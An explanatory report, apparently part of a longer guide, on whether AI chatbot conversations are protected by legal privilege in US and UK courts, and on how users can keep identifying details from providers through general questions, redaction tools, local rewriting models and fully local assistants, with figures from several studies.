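The leading ruling against protection concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company, of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. Federal agents seized devices from his home and took about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled.

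In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim on 10 February and issued his written reasons a week later. He knew of no earlier US case on the question.

No lawyer took part in the conversations. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He rejected some commentators' argument that this shouldn't matter because typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. In his view, privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client.

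He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its February 2025 privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training and could disclose personal data to third parties, including regulators. It could also disclose data in connection with a dispute, even without a subpoena. Rakoff added that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to an AI company, citing Judge Stein's ruling in the New York Times case. But Stein had accepted that ChatGPT users have some privacy interest.

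The opinion's reasoning on confidentiality depends on contract terms, which vary between accounts and change over time. In autumn 2025, Anthropic let Claude users choose whether to allow training on their conversations, and the opinion does not discuss Heppner's settings. Someone with a business account whose terms forbid training and restrict disclosure would have a better argument on confidentiality, but would still have to explain how a conversation without a lawyer could be privileged.

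The purpose of the conversations was a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them, though they conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He concluded that Heppner did not, because Claude disclaims giving it. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Such disclaimers are weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because the Berkeley audit showed that chatbots often give legal advice despite them. A man facing fraud charges who asks for a defence strategy is also plainly looking for something close to legal advice.

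Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but a document that isn't privileged when someone writes it doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer receives it.

### A lawyer's advice and a lawyer's instructions

Heppner's lawyers also pointed out that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This is the most dangerous part of the ruling for ordinary clients. A woman who pastes her lawyer's email into an AI assistant and asks for a simpler explanation may waive the privilege that protected the email. If it says that her claim is weak because she missed a medical appointment, the other side could argue that it is entitled to read that assessment.

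The result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have worked like a trained professional who helps a lawyer and is covered by the privilege. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a law firm. When a client needs an accountant to explain his finances to his lawyer, the privilege can cover what he tells the accountant for that purpose.

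The remark only raises a possibility, because Judge Rakoff didn't have to decide the point. A lawyer's instruction also wouldn't solve the confidentiality problem, because it can't change the terms of a consumer account, which Rakoff treated as a separate reason why the conversations were not privileged. The law firm Jones Walker has described a client's use of a business-grade AI tool at a lawyer's direction as the most important case still undecided.

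### Why Heppner's work-product claim also failed

Heppner had a stronger claim to work-product protection, since he wrote the reports while expecting an indictment. Rakoff assumed that Heppner had prepared them for litigation, but held that the protection covers only material a lawyer prepares or asks for, or that would reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers said the documents affected their later strategy but did not reflect their strategy at the time.

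Heppner relied on a rule of criminal procedure that excuses a defendant from giving prosecutors documents he made for his own defence. Rakoff said the rule applies only when prosecutors request documents before trial, but agents had taken Heppner's under a valid search warrant. Prosecutors can therefore use a search to obtain documents they could not have demanded from the defendant.

*Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm McGuireWoods, called Judge Rakoff's work-product ruling surprising. In *Shih v. Petal Card*, another judge in the same court had earlier protected a plaintiff's own messages about her case, whether or not a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed, arguing that the protection exists to give lawyers a private space to think. *Shih* was a civil case, so his reasoning isn't limited to criminal defendants.

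A jury convicted Heppner of fraud and related offences on 7 May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Heppner* (2025, since updated). The court had planned to sentence him on 7 October, but Kelly (2026), in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reported on 22 October that the sentencing was still to come. Defendants normally can't appeal until they have been sentenced, so an appeal ruling is probably some way off, and it may not settle the privilege question. The judge suggested that the documents could cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial, according to Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER*. If prosecutors didn't use them, an appeals court could uphold the conviction without deciding whether they were privileged.

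### The civil rulings that protected conversations

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in a civil case. Sohyon Warner was suing over race discrimination at work. She started with a lawyer but then represented herself, and said she used ChatGPT only to help draft text, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. The companies she was suing demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case.

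Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused the demand. He found that Warner's AI use was work product and that she had not waived the protection, because ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", and using them was unlikely to disclose the material to an opponent. He also ruled that the companies had asked too late and that the information was irrelevant or out of proportion to the case. Since those reasons were enough to refuse the demand, his view on work product carries less weight than it would if it were the only reason.

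The same order required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, so the companies could get her treatment records but not her ChatGPT conversations. Patti protected the ChatGPT material because Warner had used it to prepare her case, whereas therapists keep notes for other reasons. He did not find that a chatbot is more private than a therapist. If Warner had instead confided in ChatGPT about her depression, his reasoning would not have protected those chats.

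The fullest argument for protection came in March, when Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) ruled in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* Archie Morgan, another pro se litigant, was suing his former employer for discrimination. The judge began with the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which refers to a party as well as its representative. Before 1970, some courts had protected only lawyers' work, but an amendment that year extended the rule to what parties prepare themselves. Courts have since applied it to the diaries and notes of people without lawyers.

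Dominguez Braswell did not follow the Heppner ruling because it came from a criminal case, where the civil rule did not apply, and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer. A pro se litigant is both the party and the advocate, so that separation does not exist. She also thought that denying protection would further disadvantage people without lawyers just as AI was making it more realistic for them to handle their own cases.

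Other judges soon followed her. In *Tym v. Cerno*, the court said any AI conversations the plaintiff had used to prepare his filings would be work product, but it limited the ruling to "this case only", according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*

In New York, the opponents of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts, uploads and answers behind his court filings, along with any that mentioned them or their company. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found the Morgan ruling persuasive and quashed the subpoena. New York's rule protects only material prepared *solely* for litigation, and she did not apply that test to the individual conversations. A stricter judge might order disclosure of a chat in which someone discusses both a lawsuit and the stress it is causing. Fischer also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating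 the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on AI.

A Texas court went further by protecting the conversations of someone who was not acting as his own lawyer. Kris Tate, a company executive, had used ChatGPT to work through a commercial dispute. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and protected most of them. He rejected the argument that sharing information with ChatGPT necessarily waived protection, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The Texas Lawbook attributes the difference from the Heppner ruling to how each court read its own work-product rules. The Texas rule expressly includes material that a party's employees prepare for litigation.

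| Case | Who used the assistant | Whether a lawyer directed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* (federal, New York) | Criminal defendant with a lawyer | No | No protection |
| *Warner* (federal, Michigan) | Pro se plaintiff | No lawyer | Protected |
| *Morgan* (federal, Colorado) | Pro se plaintiff | No lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tym* (federal) | Plaintiff preparing his own filings | No lawyer | Protected, for that case only |
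| *Tate Group* (Texas) | Company executive | No | Mostly protected |
| *Assini* (New York) | Pro se defendant | No lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |
| *Shealy* (Massachusetts) | Partner of a plaintiff who had a lawyer | No | No protection |

All these rulings come from trial-level courts. Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions on AI conversations in about four months, none of them binding on other courts. The rulings in favour of users concern work product, and none held that attorney-client privilege covers a conversation between a user and a consumer chatbot. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a plaintiff representing herself kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath, then claimed privilege when they asked whether she was typing in their questions. The court told her there was no privilege without a lawyer.

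### Whether the user is also the advocate

The Massachusetts case shows that the division isn't simply between criminal and civil cases. In May 2025, Earl Wade Shealy Jr. received a letter about a possible default on a debt. He sent the letter and documents from the deal to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, who had ChatGPT draft a reply. Shealy had a lawyer for the transaction but did not consult the lawyer about this. When the dispute reached court, he tried to withhold the material.

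On 16 June 2026, Judge Squires-Lee ordered the ChatGPT material to be produced (Costello and Tierney, 2026, *Client AI use can sink work product protection*). She decided that neither Fields nor ChatGPT was Shealy's "representative" under the state's work-product rule (Epstein Becker Green, *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*). She did not follow the Warner and Morgan rulings because the plaintiffs in those cases had no lawyers. Her conclusion covers AI queries made by "a party's romantic partner" without a lawyer's direction (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2026), which leaves some room to argue that questions a party types themselves are protected.

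The distinction between people with and without lawyers has a sensible basis. A pro se litigant's notes do the job that a lawyer's notes do in other cases, and it would be unfair to let only one side read the other's preparation. But the federal civil rule protects material that a "party" prepares, whether or not the party has a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell herself wrote that nothing in the rule's text makes protection depend on a lawyer's involvement. If that is right, a represented plaintiff who uses Claude to organise her evidence should be protected too.

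Rakoff would answer that the protection is meant for lawyers' thinking, so it should not extend to a client working alone. That reasonably explains the doctrine's origins, but it is hard to reconcile with an amendment that added parties to the rule. The argument for protecting represented users in federal civil cases therefore seems stronger than the Heppner ruling suggests. In a criminal case, or in a state court with a narrower rule, a user shouldn't rely on this protection.

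### Whether a chatbot is a third party or a tool

The judges also disagree about what happens when someone types into a chatbot. Rakoff treated it as giving information to an outsider, and Patti treated it as using a tool. Both are partly right, because the model is software, but typing into it also sends the text to a company that stores it and whose staff may read it. Patti acknowledged that AI programs may have "administrators somewhere in the background".

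Calling the chatbot a tool doesn't settle whether a conversation is protected, either. In the Shealy case, Epstein Becker Green reports, the judge also called AI "a tool not a person" but used the point against protection, reasoning that because ChatGPT is not a person, its output could not reveal the thinking of a lawyer or other representative. That argument is stronger for the chatbot's answers than for the user's prompts, because someone who asks how to explain a gap in her medical records reveals what worries her about her case.

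A provider's access to a conversation can't be enough on its own to make it public. Lawyers and clients write to each other through Gmail every day without losing privilege, even though Google receives the text. Dominguez Braswell asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality, and cited rulings that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails and some other data that companies hold.

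The comparison with email and cloud storage shows that an outside company's involvement need not destroy an existing protection, but not that a chatbot conversation is protected to begin with. Google carries a client's email to a lawyer, who owes him confidentiality, while a chatbot user sends text to the provider to get the provider's own answer. Cloud storage is closer to a chatbot because it may involve no second person, but as Rakoff pointed out, storing notes online doesn't make them privileged.

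The email rulings also differ because they decide when the government needs a warrant. In Heppner's case, it had one. Dominguez Braswell accepted that the legal framework was different and relied only on the general principle. She added that chatbots invite people to confide in them, so it is reasonable to expect some privacy. The survey by Tran and colleagues showed that many users are less confident of their privacy.

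To decide whether using a chatbot waives work-product protection, a court can ask how likely the text is to reach the opponent, without settling whether a chatbot is more like a person or a word processor. Providers don't normally send chats to the other side in a lawsuit unless a legal process requires it, so ordinary use should not waive the protection. For privilege, the bigger obstacle is that no lawyer is involved, which a stricter privacy policy would not change.

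The Gmail comparison is most useful to a client who pastes her lawyer's email into a chatbot. The email was already privileged, so the only question is whether she waived the privilege by sharing it. If storing the email with Google didn't waive the privilege, she can argue that asking a chatbot to explain it shouldn't either, at least on an account with strict confidentiality terms. Judge Rakoff rejected that position under Claude's consumer terms, and the civil rulings don't help her much because they concern work-product protection, which is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege.

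### What a protected user may still have to reveal

Even a successful claim may not keep everything private. Morgan had to tell his former employer the name of any AI tool he had given its confidential information to. He argued that his choice of tool would reveal his strategy, but Dominguez Braswell found he had offered nothing to support this. Tate had to identify every document from the other side that he had given to ChatGPT, according to Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026). Even without the conversations, the list could show an opponent which documents he considered important.

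Expert witnesses have less protection than the people who hire them. Baker Donelson reports that in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a court ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert had used to choose which documents to analyse, because the choice was part of her method. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's recent ruling that prompts an expert's team had used in this way were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. If a patient sues a surgeon, the surgeon's lawyers may therefore see what the patient's medical expert typed about her.

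### Protective orders that restrict AI

In many lawsuits, the court issues a protective order, which limits what each side may do with confidential documents it receives from the other. In Warner's case, an October 2025 order barred both sides from uploading documents to any AI platform if they were marked confidential, according to *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (Berman, 2025). When Patti later found the demand for Warner's AI materials irrelevant or disproportionate, he noted that the companies had no evidence that she had broken this order.

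Dominguez Braswell wrote a more detailed restriction for Morgan's case. Morgan had proposed allowing "closed-circuit" tools whose terms ruled out training and human review, but she thought this left too many gaps. Under her order, a person may put confidential information into an AI tool only if a contract with the provider meets these conditions:

- The provider may not store or use the text to train or improve its model.
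- It may not disclose the text to anyone else unless that is essential to running the service, and anyone who receives it must accept equally strict duties.
- The user must be able to have all the confidential information deleted.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the order would exclude most, if not all, free and cheap mainstream tools.

ChatGPT's consumer terms, for example, don't meet all of the order's conditions. A user can turn training off, which may meet the first condition. But OpenAI may disclose data to protect itself legally and may keep some deleted chats, which the order doesn't allow. Using a temporary chat or paying for a personal plan doesn't solve these problems. A business contract might, but Morgan would have to find a provider willing to sell him one at a price he could afford. Read literally, the order could even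 exclude a model running on his own computer, where the text would never leave the machine, because he would have no contract with the model's maker.

The court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* went further, barring the parties from uploading even non-confidential documents from the other side to open AI tools, though it allowed secure, closed ones. According to Baker Donelson, one reason was that nobody can practically retrieve data once a model has trained on it. The provider's stored copy is a greater risk than training, though, and the Morgan order addresses that risk more directly by restricting disclosure and requiring deletion.

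These restrictions are harder on people without lawyers. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* notes that they raise questions about these litigants' access to the courts. A large law firm can buy an approved tool to search thousands of pages, while a pro se litigant must read them unaided or risk breaking the order. Dominguez Braswell recognised the imbalance and warned both sides not to mark too much as confidential.

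But the same order can also protect a pro se litigant's privacy. It covers medical and financial information and applies to both sides, so the employer's lawyers could not put Morgan's confidential medical records into an ordinary chatbot account either. Anyone who has to give health records to an opposing party has good reason to ask for a similar clause.

A person whose AI conversations are protected as work product can still face a penalty for uploading documents in breach of a protective order. Tate's conversations stayed mostly private, but Minerva26 reports that the court left open whether he had broken the protective order by putting the other side's documents into ChatGPT.

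### The UK tribunal's statement about ChatGPT

The best-known UK statement on AI and privilege concerns what advisers upload about their clients. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals, made it in a decision often called *Munir*, after one of the applicants. The decision covers two cases in which legal advisers had cited court judgments that did not exist. One adviser, Tahir Mohammed, also told the judges that he had pasted emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and had uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise.

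Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026), in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, warned the legal profession that uploading client letters or decision letters to ChatGPT, which they called an "open source" tool, was "to place this information on the internet in the public domain". In their view, this breached client confidentiality and waived legal privilege. They said an adviser who did this should report it to their regulator and consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law. The judges recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot for tasks like summarising.

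ChatGPT is not open source, meaning software whose code anyone may inspect, change and share. Whether a program's code is public doesn't determine who can read a user's messages. A conversation with ChatGPT stays in the user's account and on OpenAI's servers, where strangers can't read it unless the user shares a link or someone leaks it. Copilot also sends text to a company's servers. Microsoft offers consumer and business versions on different terms, and those terms matter far more to confidentiality than whether the software is closed source.

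The mistake weakens the legal conclusion. Under English law, sharing a document with one outsider in confidence doesn't necessarily end privilege against everyone else. If an upload does not make a letter public, a court would have to examine the provider's terms to decide whether the letter was still confidential. The privilege also belongs to the client. Lindsley and colleagues did not explain how an adviser could give it up by uploading a letter without the client's agreement.

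Nobody in these cases was trying to obtain the letters, so the judges did not need to decide whether the letters were still privileged, and a later court could take a different view. Advisers would still be unwise to ignore the warning, because sending an asylum seeker's papers to a personal ChatGPT account can breach the duty of confidentiality even if no stranger ever reads them.

The warning does not directly cover an applicant without an adviser, who owes nobody a duty to keep her own story confidential. English law can protect confidential material that someone creates mainly to prepare for litigation, even if that person has no lawyer. That could cover notes for an asylum appeal, but probably not notes for a first application to the Home Office, which comes before any litigation. If she made the notes with a chatbot, the Home Office could cite the tribunal's statement to argue that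 they were already public. She would have a good counterargument, but she might have to present it without a lawyer.

### What four kinds of user can expect

The table shows what these rulings mean for people deciding whether to type something into an AI assistant. The rulings apply existing law, and a proposed new privilege for AI conversations would change some of the answers.

| User | Likely position | Main uncertainty | Safer course |
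|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant with a lawyer who consults a chatbot on his own | No privilege. In a criminal case, probably no work-product protection either | Civil courts disagree about represented users, and Texas is more protective | Take the question to the lawyer, and never paste the lawyer's advice into a chat |
| Pro se plaintiff in a US civil case | No privilege, but probably work-product protection for chats that prepare the case | No appeals court has settled the point, and health chats unrelated to preparing the case have no such protection | Keep case preparation in separate chats, and check the protective order before uploading anything |
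| US client whose lawyer tells her to use the tool | The best chance of both protections | No ruling settles it, and consumer terms could defeat confidentiality | Get the instruction in writing first, and use an account from the lawyer with strict limits on training and disclosure |
| Asylum applicant in the UK | Possible protection for appeal preparation, but probably none for a first application | The tribunal's statement that ChatGPT places text in the public domain | Ask a regulated adviser, and keep the adviser's letters and the details of the claim out of consumer chatbots |

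## Keeping identifying details out of the provider's hands

If a user never sends a detail, the provider can't leak it and no court can order the provider to produce it. Users can withhold details in five ways, listed roughly in order of effort.

| Option | What the provider receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a general question | A question without personal facts | The user has to know which facts matter |
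| Redact the message | The facts without names and other identifying details | The remaining facts can still identify someone |
| Have a small model on the user's own computer rewrite the message | A reworded message | Small models miss things |
| Run the whole assistant on the user's own computer | Nothing | Answers may be worse, and the chats stay on the computer |
| Use a service that runs in sealed hardware | The full message, in a form its staff should be unable to read | Few services offer it, and the user must still trust several companies |

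### General questions

A general question works well when the answer is the same for everyone in the user's position, as with the man who asked whether dolutegravir and an antacid can be taken together, but badly when the user doesn't know which fact changes the answer. The woman on a blood thinner may not think to mention it when she asks about ibuprofen. She can avoid this problem by asking what would make ibuprofen unsafe, then checking the list against her own medicines.

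Leaving out irrelevant details often doesn't make the answer worse. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed the statements one at a time and had a model score the new answers. Removing health details raised the score by only 0.19 points when the user wanted a task done, but lowered it by 5.78 points when the user wanted a personal or supportive conversation. These were general prompts in which health was often irrelevant, so the result doesn't mean that users can leave the diagnosis out of a medical question and still get as good an answer.

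### The nurse's message, rewritten

Suppose the nurse in treatment for opioid addiction names her city of 500,000 people and writes: "I'm a 34-year-old woman and a nurse, and I take buprenorphine for opioid addiction. I'm having a wisdom tooth out on Thursday. What should I ask the dentist to give me for the pain?"

The answer depends on the buprenorphine, which can weaken the effect of other opioid painkillers, and not on her job, her city or the day. She could instead write: "A woman in her thirties takes buprenorphine for opioid addiction. What pain relief should she ask for after having a wisdom tooth out?" If the rest of the chat still reveals that she lives in a certain region of 5 million people, the arithmetic changes as follows.

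| Detail | Share who match | Expected number of people left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | | 5,000,000 |
| Woman | 50% | 2,500,000 |
| In her thirties | 14% | 350,000 |
| In opioid treatment | 0.5% | 1,750 |

The original details would match an expected 0.4 people. Dropping her job multiplied that number by 50, using a larger region multiplied it by 10, and making her age vaguer multiplied it by about nine. Her age hardly affects the assistant's answer, and leaving it out altogether would raise the number to 12,500.

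A colleague who has heard about both the tooth and the treatment could still recognise her.

### How redaction software works

Redaction software looks for identifying details and removes them or replaces them with a label such as "[NAME]". It uses three main methods, often together.

Pattern matching searches for text with a fixed format, such as an email address or a phone number. It is fast and predictable, but it can miss names, most of which have no fixed format, and phone numbers spelled out in words.

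Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled examples to mark the names of people, places and organisations. It can recognise an unfamiliar name from the words around it, but it often misses organisations whose names look like ordinary words, and it also marks harmless text.

A general language model can read the whole passage and find details that the other methods overlook, such as a nickname. It is slower, and it may miss a detail or change the meaning when it rewrites a sentence.

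*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested each method on intensive-care nursing notes with fake identifiers in place of the real ones. The language model ran on Burkin's own computer.

| Method | Share of identifiers found | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Named-entity recognition | 87.0% | 58.3% |
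| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |

In the final test, which used separate notes, all three methods together found 98.9% of the identifiers, but nearly half of what they removed was harmless. If each identifier has a 98.9% chance of removal, a medical record with 50 of them has a more than 40% chance of still containing at least one. Asking the model to check its own work made things worse, because it put back about a quarter of the true identifiers.

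Burkin's software could score perfectly on this test and still leave in details that might identify the nurse. He followed a HIPAA standard that allows ages under 90 to remain and does not list occupations among the identifiers to remove, so the software would remove her city but could leave "34-year-old", "nurse" and "opioid addiction".

OpenAI's free Privacy Filter is a small model that runs on the user's computer. It looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data*. It too has no category for diagnoses, jobs or employers.

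OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter, an open-source model that strips personal data from text, has an F1 score above 0.97 on a corrected test set. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate evaluation on 32 datasets, found a score of only 0.46 on invented medical and legal questions, though still well above that of Microsoft's free tool, Presidio. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that OpenAI recommends having a person check the result in sensitive cases.

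### What a reader can still work out

Counting the identifiers a tool finds doesn't show whether someone can still identify the writer. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They chose 100 profiles from US census data, all of people who were almost unique in their combination of five ordinary facts, such as state, date of birth and occupation. They gave each person an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number, and had GPT-4.1 write these details into a medical appointment, chatbot conversation or meeting.

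Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to try to recover the redacted details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or if the recovered facts would fit fewer than about five people in the US.

| Redaction method | Details in standard form | Details written in unusual ways | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
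| Microsoft's Azure tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with a prompt listing what to hide | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Repeated rewriting, given the exact list of facts to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Azure's tool did best among the ready-made tools, partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. Azure's tool and GPT-4.1 normally run on a company's servers, so using either one to clean a message sends the original to another company.

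The last two rows describe the same method with different instructions, and the failure rate for details in standard form rose from 2% to 56%. Users are therefore better off telling a redaction tool exactly what to hide ("my job, my town and my age") than just asking it to remove personal information. The percentages would be lower for an ordinary message, because the researchers chose people who were unusually easy to single out. But they did not count health conditions as identifying facts, and a rare illness can greatly reduce the number of people a message could describe.

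*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduces repeated rewriting. One model guesses the writer's age, job, location and other attributes and explains which clues it used. Another model rewrites those clues, and the process repeats. On comments from 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original text, 66.3% after Azure's redaction and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting.

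In a separate test, 50 human raters gave the rewritten text an average readability score of 0.89 out of 1, against 0.38 for Azure's. Broad facts were the hardest to hide. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could still name the writer's country in 46.1% of cases, but the city in only 1.3%.

Access to search makes it easier for an attacker to identify someone. In the sample of 143 interviews that Wen and Li used to test name masking, the 12 model set-ups identified the person 75.1% of the time on average before any redaction and 62.0% after it. Masking names and then paraphrasing the text lowered the average to 45.9%. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The interviewees again had a public presence online, which makes them easier to find than most patients.

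Some descriptions, such as "a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor", identify a person through relationships. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 invented texts of this kind, and a small model judged that 19 still identified their subject after redaction and all 20 after rephrasing. The sample is tiny and the judge was weak, but the difficulty is real. Someone asking how to handle a custody dispute with a well-known local surgeon can't leave out the relationship, because the question depends on it.

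### What redaction does to the answer

Removing details can make the answer worse, though studies disagree about how much. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) used 237 real ChatGPT requests that contained personal details. GPT-4o-mini's answers were at least as good as the original answers for 88.2% of the requests when they were left intact, but for only 77.2% when the details were removed. In a smaller test by Agyemang and colleagues, a model picked the answer to the unredacted text over the answer to the redacted text in 39 of 50 cases.

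In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found no substantial loss on the legal and medical texts they tried. Their results probably differ from Li and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Li and colleagues' requests included job applications, which need the applicant's employer and experience, whereas a summary of a court judgment is just as useful with "[NAME]" in it.

False details are riskier than missing ones when the user wants a factual answer. Liu and colleagues found that when the user wanted a task done, answers scored 14.04 points higher if a health detail was deleted than if it was replaced with an invented one, because the replacement led the model to reason from the wrong illness. In supportive conversations, replacement did slightly better. Someone who changes "kidney disease" to "asthma" before asking about a painkiller could get confident advice that is dangerous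 for her. If she leaves out the illness, she may at least get a warning to check.

### A legal message that redaction would ruin

The woman who slipped in the supermarket was looking at her phone when she fell. Suppose her medical bills were $10,000, the store offers her $8,000, and she wants to ask an assistant whether to accept. She can safely leave out the name of the chain, her county and the date of the hearing, which would lead a stranger to the court file. Her question could then read, "A shopper in Ohio slipped on a wet floor while looking at her phone. Her medical bills were $10,000 and the store has offered $8,000. Should she accept?"

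She can't leave out the phone, because without it the assistant would probably tell her to refuse an offer that doesn't cover her bills, even though the phone may make that offer reasonable. If a jury valued her claim at $15,000 but put 40% of the blame on her, she would receive $9,000, and only after the cost and risk of a trial. In a few states, sharing any of the blame could leave her with nothing, so she has to include the state too.

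If she asked a general question about how Ohio treats people who are partly at fault, she would learn the rule without admitting fault herself. But she would still have to judge how much blame a jury would assign her, which is what she needed help with.

The store's lawyers would most like to read her admission, which is the detail she has to leave in. They already know who she is, so removing the names doesn't protect her from them. If she needs to discuss the admission, a lawyer is the safest choice, though a model running on her own computer at least keeps it away from a provider.

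### What redaction can't hide from the account holder's records

Redaction helps if text leaks without account data, as when a researcher publishes a set of chats or a company trains on conversations it has separated from their users. It doesn't hide the writer from anyone with a warrant for a logged-in account, because the provider's records link each message to an email address and often to a payment card. Agyemang and colleagues point out that removing an employer's name from a prompt is likewise useless if the employer pays the bill.

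Only facts that the user never entered stay private from investigators with a warrant, a thief with the password or a relative using the user's device. A blackmailer who opens a nurse's account could learn where she works if she has ever mentioned it there. Her employer's name may already be in chat memory or an old conversation about her shifts.

### Having a local model rewrite the message

A local model runs on the user's own computer, so it can read the full message without sending it anywhere. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that uses a local model to check messages to ChatGPT. The extension highlights personal details before the user sends them and offers to replace each with a label or a vaguer phrase, such as "near Central Park" for a street address. When ChatGPT answers, the extension puts the original names back on the user's screen.

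Zhou and colleagues had 12 people try the extension with Llama 3 8B, which can run on a small desktop computer such as a Mac Mini, and with the much larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o helped them remove more unnecessary details, but they liked the two versions about equally. That is encouraging for local models, but it also suggests that users don't notice what a tool has missed. Users also have to trust the maker of such an extension, because it has the same access to their conversations as the extensions that Koi caught copying conversations.

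PAPILLON goes further by using a local model to rewrite the whole request without the private details. A cloud model answers the new request, and the local model combines that answer with the original message. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, the final answers were at least as good as the original answers for 85.5% of requests, recovering most of the quality lost to simple redaction. Only 7.5% of the private details reached the cloud model. The rewriting sometimes went badly wrong. When one user asked for help with an email, the request sent to the cloud model was about cheap ways to travel.

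The 7.5% figure is probably too low for health and legal messages. Li and colleagues tested requests about job applications, finance and emails, where the private details were mostly names and companies. Liu and colleagues used a broader definition that covered any statement revealing a personal attribute. They trained a small local model, Veilmind-4B, to remove such statements, but even in its stricter mode it left 40.5% of them in. PAPILLON did only slightly better on the same test. A user should therefore read the rewritten message before sending it.

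### Running the whole assistant locally

Li and colleagues also gave the full requests to Llama 3.1 8B alone, so nothing left the computer. Its answers matched or beat the originals for 81.5% of the requests, four points below PAPILLON. For these everyday tasks, the small model with full requests did better than the stronger cloud model with redacted ones, which scored 77.2%.

Agyemang and colleagues found a similar advantage in handling simple requests locally. Redaction alone left 15.3% of the personal details in 500 invented texts wholly or partly exposed. When a local model first answered the requests it classified as simple, which was 94% of them, the figure fell to 1.2%. The researchers did not check whether those local answers were good enough.

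The main hardware requirement is memory. Programs for home use usually round each of a model's parameters, the values it learned in training, to about four bits, or half a byte. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 4 GB, which fits on many ordinary laptops, though longer conversations need extra memory. Burkin ran Google's Gemma 4 26B, which takes about 13 GB, on a gaming graphics card with 16 GB. The model processed a nursing note in about 0.4 seconds, partly because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time.

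Gemma detected 95.6% of the identifiers in Burkin's notes, which shows that current models of this size can read messy medical text. But finding a name is much easier than judging a drug interaction, and neither his test nor the one by Li and colleagues measured the quality of medical or legal advice. A local model is a sensible choice for explaining a letter, summarising a record or drafting a complaint. Its user should check doses, interactions and deadlines elsewhere, because a small model stores fewer facts and may not include recent changes in the law.

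Larger downloadable models can be much stronger. Kimi K3 was among the five best set-ups at identifying people in Wen and Li's tests, but it needs a server with far more memory than a home computer has.

Free programs such as Ollama download AI models and run them on the user's own computer. Some also offer cloud models in the same menu, so a user can check that a model is running locally by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether it still answers.

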